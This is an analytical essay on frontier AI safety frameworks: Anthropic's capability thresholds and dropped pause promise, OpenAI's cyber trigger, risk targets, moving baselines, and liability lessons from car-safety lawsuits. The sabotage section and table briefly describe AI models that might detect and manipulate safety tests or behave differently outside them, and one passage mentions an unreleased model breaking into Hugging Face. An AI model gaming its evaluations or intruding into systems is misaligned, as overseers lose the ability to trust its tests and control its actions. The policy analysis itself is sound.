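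Anthropic had to apply its trigger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect more strongly against misuse and theft of the model. Fortune (2025) reported that all of Anthropic's earlier models had been at level 2, and that the company had not ruled out level 2 for Opus 4. Anthropic called the move a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

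In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, according to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. He said only that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

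Anthropic's rule required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Under such a rule, evaluators only need to ask whether they can still make a good case that a model can't help a novice build a weapon. They don't need to show that it can, which would be very hard to test safely.

The trigger led Anthropic to build classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without this policy or one very like it. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, and other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt.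 The policy gave people with other priorities a reason to cooperate. This supports the claim that staff know what to do once a model crosses a trigger.

The security requirements were less clear. According to Karnofsky, some people thought ASL-3 security meant stopping theft even by skilled employees with authorised access to the model, while others thought it meant something much easier. A developer can therefore know its model needs the next set of safeguards and still be unsure what those safeguards must achieve.

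Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against misuse met the standard. The public version leaves out company secrets and details that might help attackers, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check all the evidence behind it.

Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't know how dangerous its models were in biology. Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

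Anthropic's uncertainty mattered because the company had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Doubt about the biological threshold was enough to justify better protection within Anthropic, but it made a weak case to anyone outside.

### OpenAI's cyber trigger

OpenAI was also unsure at first. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI settled its question within weeks, while Anthropic had not settled its own about biology after nine months.

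Much of the difference probably comes from the subject being tested. Evaluators can set up a copy of a real computer system and let a model attack it. If the model finds an unknown flaw and uses it to get in, it has demonstrated the dangerous ability directly, so evaluators don't have to infer it from a quiz or a harmless substitute. Another team can then try the same attack to see whether it works.

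A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI had underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, so it knew that a reassuring judgement can be wrong. On the easy biology tests, as Karnofsky pointed out in 2024, a poor score is good evidence that a model is harmless, but a high score proves little. It is therefore easier for outsiders to check that a model has crossed a cyber trigger than that it hasn't, while in biology it is easier to check that a model is still well short of the trigger.

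### Triggers without fixed tests

Outsiders can repeat the decisive test only if the developer has said which test that is. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The company dropped them in October 2024 because such tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. From then on, staff had to argue from all the available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold.

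In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make strong arguments for safety instead. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

This flexibility makes sense because fixed tests go out of date, and a careful argument that draws on many tests may be more accurate than any single score. But an outsider then has to judge the argument, much as they would have to judge a risk estimate. They can repeat each test and still disagree about what the results mean together.

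Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research has moved furthest from something that can be tested. Under the 2024 policy, a model crossed a single threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, as judged by its performance on representative tasks, or dramatically speed up AI development. In March 2025 the company split these into two thresholds. In early February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, which concerned the entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

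Two weeks later Anthropic replaced both thresholds with a single one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that it was essentially the higher of the two, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

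Anthropic counts a speed-up as dramatic if progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and at least twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic measures the pace by multiplication. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the gain would have to be

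9 × 9 = 81

Suppose the company measures a 40-fold gain in one year. If a normal year would have brought a ninefold gain, double speed would be 9 × 9 = 81, and progress is well short of it. If a normal year would have brought only a sixfold gain, double speed would be 6 × 6 = 36, and the model has met this part of the test. Anthropic can look up how fast it moved in the past, but it can only estimate how fast it would be moving now without AI's help, just as anyone can only estimate how many people would have attempted an attack if a model had never existed.

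The observed pace of progress also gives less warning than a test before release, because by the time a company sees that the pace has doubled, its models are already doing much of the research. Anthropic's definition lets the company act on an expected doubling too, but then it has to rely on a forecast.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision excludes cases in which AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic excluded them because it wants to catch the point at which AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions make the definition clearer, but outsiders had to check Anthropic's models against three wordings in less than five months.

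### When crossing a trigger is expensive

Koessler and colleagues warned that a company would be tempted to underestimate a risk if a high estimate could stop a release. Karnofsky's 2026 account of working with Anthropic's old policy suggests that a capability trigger creates the same temptation.

The next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have greatly harmed the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it.

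He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

Karnofsky had pushed for the policy change for about a year, so his account supports a decision he already favoured. It is still valuable evidence because he was admitting a weakness in his own employer's judgements. Williams and Freund also list this incentive among the justifications for the new policy.

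In 2024 Karnofsky counted it as a strength of if-then commitments that developers would be worse off without safeguards and so would be pushed to build them. That is roughly what happened with ASL-3, whose safeguards Anthropic could build at a reasonable cost. But a developer that can't build the safeguards in time has a strong reason to decide that its model doesn't need them yet. A rule to treat a threshold as crossed when in doubt is much harder to follow when that means pausing for several years than when it means building a better filter.

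A more exact trigger would leave staff less room to reach a convenient conclusion. If a policy names a benchmark and a score of 50%, they can't easily explain away a score of 60%, although they could still test the model half-heartedly. With a trigger such as "significantly help", they can decide that the model hasn't met it without falsifying anything.

The remedies that Koessler and colleagues propose for risk estimates would also work for triggers. Outside testers could check whether a model has reached the trigger. Or a company could ask separate specialists how much the model helps with each laboratory procedure, without telling them what result would require the company to add safeguards.

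Anthropic has adopted limited outside review. Under version 3.4, it must have an independent reviewer examine its regular risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

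But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold. Karnofsky found this kind of judgement the most exposed to pressure, and a company that wrongly placed a model below the threshold could also avoid the mandatory review. Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and it describes its own attempts as an experiment. So far, it has reduced the pressure on its judgements mainly by giving up its promise to pause.

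### Which risks are easier to check

Developers are right that a test score is easier to check than a probability. Whether a trigger is also easier to check depends on how closely evaluators can imitate the harm in a test.

| Risk | What evaluators can test | What a trigger still leaves to judgement | What a risk estimate needs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether the model can break into copies of real systems | Whether a failed attempt shows that it lacks the ability | Number of attackers, speed of repairs, damage per attack |
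| Biological attacks by novices | Knowledge of biology and help with harmless procedures | Whether the help would carry over to a real weapon | Number of attempts and chance of success |
| Automated AI research | Performance on research tasks | How fast research would go without AI | How faster progress would lead to harm |
| Sabotage by an AI model | Behaviour in simulated situations | Whether the model would behave the same way outside a test | How often it would try and how much damage it could do |

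The advantage of capability triggers is clearest for cyberattacks, because a successful attack on a test system proves the ability and other people can reproduce the attack. Risk estimates are also easiest to check for cybercrime, so a developer could use a trigger before release and a risk estimate afterwards, and learn from the difference between them.

In biology, a capability trigger is easy to check while models are weak. A model that fails simple questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, and a developer can establish this in a few days without estimating anything. Once models pass the simple tests, as Anthropic's now do, most of this advantage disappears. Evaluators then have to run long trials and judge how far the results apply to a real attack. An estimate of the yearly risk would require the same judgement and a guess at the number of attempts, so it remains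 harder to check than a trigger.

Evaluators can still repeat tests of particular tasks, but the results no longer determine whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. That now depends on a comparison with a world in which AI did not help. An outsider can question the assumptions behind that comparison but can't test them, which is also true of most risk estimates.

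Sabotage is the hardest case for both methods. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely. It therefore depends on how people use a system as well as what the system can do. Anthropic also warns that AI models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and might eventually produce much of the evidence used to judge their safety. Repeating a test offers little protection against such manipulation, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

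## Whether one developer can promise an absolute level of risk

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk of a catastrophe depends on every frontier developer. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

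A pause by one developer could make the world less safe, depending on how the others react. Suppose five developers' models each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, or 1 point in total (all figures invented). If one developer stops, the total falls to 0.8 points. But the others might take less care without a careful rival to keep up with. If each of the four went from 0.2 to 0.25 points, the total would be back at 1, and any further rise would make the pause harmful.

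If the careful developer's own model added only 0.04 points, the other four developers would cancel out its pause if the risk each added rose to just 0.21 points. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a developer whose model adds little risk, and that developer could easily keep to a limit on the risk it adds. When a developer's model is dangerous, a pause removes more risk, and its rivals would have to add much more risk to cancel that out.

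There is little evidence about how rivals would react. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that good practices spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but also to some extent for others. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If he is right, restraint can also win a company influence. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, would test this much more severely than anything Anthropic has done.

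### The old promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This was a limit on absolute risk, but Anthropic gave no probability for "acceptable". It applied the limit through capability triggers, each requiring the safeguards that Anthropic thought would keep the risk acceptable.

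The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to act.

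Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its earlier policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did. That overstates how unconditional the promise was, because it had an exception in a footnote.

### What version 3.0 changed

Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept one list of safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The table summarises both lists as of version 3.4, which took effect in July.

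| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably including security against state-level theft |
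| AI in a position to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Research stronger security, keep central records of AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering every user, including state-backed teams, as well as malicious insiders and the AI itself |

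Anthropic stopped promising the much stronger protections that its old policy would have required for more capable models, but it did not weaken the protections it already had.

The recommendations also show that a developer can write a risk criterion without a number. "Significantly more likely" describes a change in the probability of harm, which a capability trigger doesn't. But Anthropic doesn't say how large a change is significant, or whether to measure it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model raises one group's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and another group's from 10% to 11%. The first chance grows tenfold and the second by a tenth, but the second increase adds about 1,000 times as much risk.

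To turn this criterion into a risk target, Anthropic would have to define the harm, choose a baseline and a period, and replace "significantly" with a figure. It would also have to state how confident a "strong argument" should make the reader. None of these choices depends on what other developers do.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it need not keep waiting if it believes it has lost a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until it at least matches their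 efforts to reduce risk.

A single careless competitor can prevent both promises from applying. If four companies can show that their models are safe and a fifth can't, Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every company has strong safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

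Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July without restoring the general promise to pause. The April revision clarified that the company might also pause in other circumstances. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That is broader than either promise in the policy, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

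For its own plans, Anthropic now relies on public goals that it can miss without having to delay a model. One was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was measurable and didn't depend on competitors, but meeting it doesn't show how much risk remains.

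### How a Risk Report states likelihoods

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it considers industry-wide risk high and defends its decision partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, it must also compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

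In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expresses likelihoods in words in its headline claims about misaligned AI. It calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it considers the resulting catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It describes the expected harm from misalignment it knows about as "low".

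These statements form part of a risk model, but readers can put very different numbers on them. Assume that hidden misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless something prevented it. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The remaining risk would be

1/100 × 0.4 = 0.4%

Another might read them as 1 in 1,000 and 80%, which gives

1/1,000 × 0.2 = 0.02%

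Both readers could agree with the whole report, and their estimates of the risk could still differ by a factor of 20. Neither could tell whether Anthropic had met a limit of, say, 0.1%.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In this case, METR could endorse the judgement about risk more firmly than it could say whether the models had crossed the threshold. But "low" is a broad category, and METR might have found it much harder to endorse a figure such as 1 in 5,000.

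Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the review before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had removed a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what had sped up the research would harm Anthropic commercially and might help others speed up too. Competition therefore limits what a company will publish as well as what it will promise.

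### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic can expect its research to speed up without attributing this to any model it has released.

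The old policy had a similar threshold, and Karnofsky thought that meeting its security requirements would have meant a pause or something close to it. But under the new policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the plans in the last row of the table, and it must pause only if the conditions about its competitors apply.

Karnofsky had predicted that a company would assess its models more honestly if an unwelcome finding didn't force it to stop. Anthropic's announcement gives his prediction some support. The company announced the finding nine days before its shares were due to start trading, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. But METR had just said publicly that an earlier crossing was plausible, so Anthropic would have struggled to deny the crossing anyway. The announcement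 also had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy.

### Fixed and moving baselines

When developers compare a model's risk with a baseline, the choice of baseline can decide the result. OpenAI's baseline for biology is fixed at 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for new chemical and biological weapons. Meta and Microsoft use moving baselines, which can lead to the "risk creep" that the Forum and Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

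The invented biological example shows how this can happen. Without AI, the yearly risk was about 0.5%. Suppose each new model, whichever company releases it, makes an attacker 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the best model already available. Every developer will approve a model with an uplift of 1.2 or less.

| Number of releases | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over the world without AI | Yearly risk |
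|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.61% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 0.81% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.59 | 1.30% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 6.73 | 3.36% |

With a moving baseline, all these models are acceptable, because none raises the chance of success by more than a tenth. Yet after twenty releases, the yearly risk is almost seven times what it was at the start. With a fixed baseline, developers would have to add safeguards from the second release onwards.

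The fixed baseline is less helpful to a company deciding whether to withhold the tenth model. Attackers could still use the ninth, so withholding the tenth would lower the yearly risk from 1.30% to 1.18%. Most of the uplift of 2.59 comes from models that the company can't withdraw, especially if competitors made them. A developer will therefore underestimate the danger the industry has created together if it looks only at marginal risk, and may overestimate how much it can achieve by stopping if it looks only at absolute risk.

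Risk Reports can include both absolute and marginal risk, but Anthropic has not said what level of absolute risk would make it stop when its marginal risk is small. It can therefore report that the industry is dangerous, explain that its own contribution is minor, and continue if the required people approve. If every developer reasoned this way, nobody would stop the rise shown in the table.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

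Critics objected most strongly to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that he thought called its commitment to safety into question. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that one of these was abandoning the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replied by citing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. These are evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, but they don't show that it would pause for a long time without a rule requiring it.

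Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn a great deal of public attention, and the company could have shown how seriously it took the danger by pausing. They didn't expect the same effect if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a report but defended the release. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

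Williams and Freund came to support the change on balance because they thought the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception to avoid pausing, which would have encouraged it to argue that each increase in marginal risk was small. They preferred an open change of policy to a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying its most capable models.

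Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to critics that he had never intended such policies to cause a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards sooner and to give regulators tested practices. METR's early description of the idea had already suggested an exception for developers whose competitors rushed ahead. But he regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

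He also doubted that anyone could specify in advance when a unilateral pause would help. In the political climate of 2026, he expected a company that paused to look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thought governments would be more likely to listen to a call for a general slowdown if it came from a company that was winning. But he accepted that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, and said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

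Some critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and couldn't recall encountering such promises himself.

The exception weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but some of the criticism stands. The exception applied only if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy while saying that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the change went further than the exception allowed. Karnofsky argued against waiting because staff needed to know which safeguards to work on, and he thought the old requirements were already distorting those choices. This is a reason to revise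 the promise, but people who relied on it could still fairly feel misled.

### Total risk and added risk

Anthropic is right that no single company can control the total risk, since other developers could still cause a catastrophe even if Anthropic closed. But a company has much more control over the risk its own models add, which is the risk the old policy concerned. It can strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or withhold a model. Anthropic has shown that keeping such a promise could be very expensive and might have bad side effects, but not that it would be impossible.

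To justify continuing on those grounds, a developer has to judge both how much risk its model would add and how much more dangerous its competitors would become if it stopped. The second judgement is at least as uncertain as the estimates that developers consider too immature for a risk target. A company that considers risk estimates too rough to justify stopping should also be cautious about claiming that the world is safer because it continues.

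A cap on the risk each release adds would not keep the total low by itself. If each release in the table could add at most 0.1 percentage points, developers could still publish the first eight models, and the yearly risk would more than double to 1.07%. To prevent this, they would need a limit on the total and an agreed way to divide it, much as the US space industry once divided its limit among different launch hazards. Anthropic thinks outside bodies overseeing every relevant developer would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessment and limit the speed of AI development.

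Such legislation would need a way to judge the assessments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi values the embarrassing and alarming details that companies have revealed in their risk reports, but worries that a company could satisfy a reporting requirement without taking it seriously. A maximum probability would make it clearer what a report had to show, though a company could still skew its estimate.

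Competition does not explain why developers prefer capability triggers to numbers. The commitment that Anthropic dropped contained no maximum probability, and capability triggers determined when it would apply. A company that promises to stop when its model can replace its researchers is as exposed to competition as one that promises to stop at a yearly risk of 1 in 500, because either promise could require it to stop.

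A developer could therefore publish a risk target with the same exceptions that Anthropic attaches to its other promises. It could also publish the figure as a goal, as Anthropic does with its plans for better safeguards, and explain any failure to meet it. Conditional promises might even be easier to keep if developers measured risk in the same unit. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough, and comparable risk estimates would give it some of that information.

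## Whether a published risk number increases legal liability

A company that writes down the chance of a disaster might later have to explain the figure to a jury. This would be an understandable reason to avoid risk targets, but the Frontier Model Forum does not mention it in its two documents on thresholds, and OpenAI does not include it among its stated reasons. Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections to risk targets, and the company's own liability is not one of them. In a footnote, they say they are concerned with risks to society and leave out legal and financial risks to the company.

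Anyone who attributes this motive to developers is therefore inferring it, mostly from other industries. The best evidence comes from lawsuits against American car makers, in which the companies' risk analyses helped plaintiffs win very large awards.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensatory damages, which pay for a victim's losses, and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

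Under California law, Grimshaw had to prove only that Ford knew the probable consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them, not that it wanted to hurt anyone. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could burst at 21 miles per hour, and engineers had passed the results up to the executives who approved the car. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Grimshaw's. Managers had also discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying such changes. The court described Ford's reasoning as "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

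An AI developer with a risk target could face a similar accusation. Suppose a developer publishes a ceiling of 1 in 500 a year for attacks that kill 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate the risk from a new model at 1 in 1,000, so it releases the model, and then such an attack happens. The victims' lawyers could use the estimate to show that the company had foreseen the attack. They could also multiply the ceiling by the number of deaths,

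1,000 × 1/500 = 2

and tell the jury that the company had decided in advance that it could accept an average of two deaths a year.

Keeping the estimate secret would offer little protection. Ford's reports were internal, but Grimshaw's lawyers still presented them to the jury. Fear of liability is therefore more a reason to avoid estimating risk at all than to estimate it privately. OpenAI says it already estimates the probability of severe harm where feasible, so it has accepted part of this legal risk without publishing a limit on that probability.

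The wording of the law might help a developer with a low risk estimate. Ford complained that the judge had told the jury to consider whether the company disregarded the "possible" results of its conduct. A safer design is almost always possible, so a jury could condemn nearly any product on that basis. The appeal court agreed that "probable" would have been more accurate, though it didn't think the difference had affected the verdict. When a company sells many cars with a weak fuel tank, some deaths are almost certain. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year will most likely never happen while the model is in use, so a developer could argue that it hadn't disregarded a probable harm.

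A plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California would also need stronger evidence today. The court in Grimshaw's case refused to require "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, but state law now requires it, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains.

### What mock jurors punished

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argues that juries sometimes punish a company for analysing a risk at all, whatever they think of the decision that followed. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after six people suffered burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. A GM engineer had calculated in 1973 that preventing fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. According to the plaintiffs, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes one juror who told reporters, "We're just like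 numbers, I feel, to them."

A verdict like this can't show how much the analysis mattered, because the jury also heard about the burns and the design of the car. To separate these effects, Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people different versions of an invented car accident. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the car's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but decided against it. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensatory damages. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

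Viscusi later tested two more versions on about 200 other people. The table shows his results for five versions in which the change would have cost $4 million per life saved.

| What the company had done | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000, the size of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
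| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis used for the decision, with an account of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's practice and put the highest value on a life received by far the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that the jurors treated the $3 million as an anchor, a starting figure they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety. Explaining why companies do such analyses brought the median penalty back down to the level for no analysis. The share who wanted to punish the company also fell to 76%, but the second study had only about a hundred people in each group, so that drop could be due to chance.

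These results give a company's lawyers good reason to worry about written risk analyses, but they are weaker evidence that the jurors were irrational. Viscusi reports that economic research of the time valued preventing a death at about $7 million, so saving ten lives was worth $70 million, far more than the $40 million the change would have cost. The company had made the wrong decision even by Viscusi's own test, so it is not surprising that most people in every group wanted to punish it. But the wrong decision doesn't explain why the awards rose when the company had done an analysis, since the decision was the same each time.

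### From car accidents to AI

Viscusi's experiments measured reactions to a price on human life. A risk target sets a maximum probability and needn't include a price, so jurors may have no dollar figure to use as an anchor. They might still find a target of 1 in 500 callous, but Viscusi didn't test that.

He also told participants that a court had already awarded compensation, so his results concern the size of the punishment and don't show whether a written estimate makes a court more likely to hold the company liable. In every version, the company had declined to make the change that would have prevented the deaths. A developer that used its risk target to justify stronger safeguards, and then suffered a catastrophe anyway, would be in a different position. The version in which similar studies had led to safer cars comes closest to that situation, and it produced one of the two lowest median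 awards.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun calls the study a "survey-administered mock juror experiment" and doesn't find the result surprising after the controversy over the Pinto. Some participants may have had that case in mind. Survey participants also don't hear weeks of evidence. Real juries might be harsher, though. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews a book on about twenty experiments by Viscusi and others. One of the main findings he lists is that awards became larger and more variable when people deliberated as juries.

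Judges then correct some jury decisions, as the trial judge did when he cut the award against Ford by 97%. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors and were less likely to expect zero risk. The jurors' errors were especially large when the chance of an accident was low and the loss would be great. This is worrying for AI developers because their safety frameworks deal with catastrophes of that kind.

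Causation would also be harder to prove in an AI case. The Pinto's fuel tank burst in front of witnesses, but if terrorists used an AI model while planning an attack, their victims would have to show that the model made a difference. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, under which conduct counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk targets, too, should count only harms that pass such a test.

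A risk estimate could help the developer here. If a model makes attackers 1.2 times as likely to succeed, then out of every 1.2 successful attacks, one would have succeeded without it. The chance that the model was decisive in any particular attack is

(1.2 − 1) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17%

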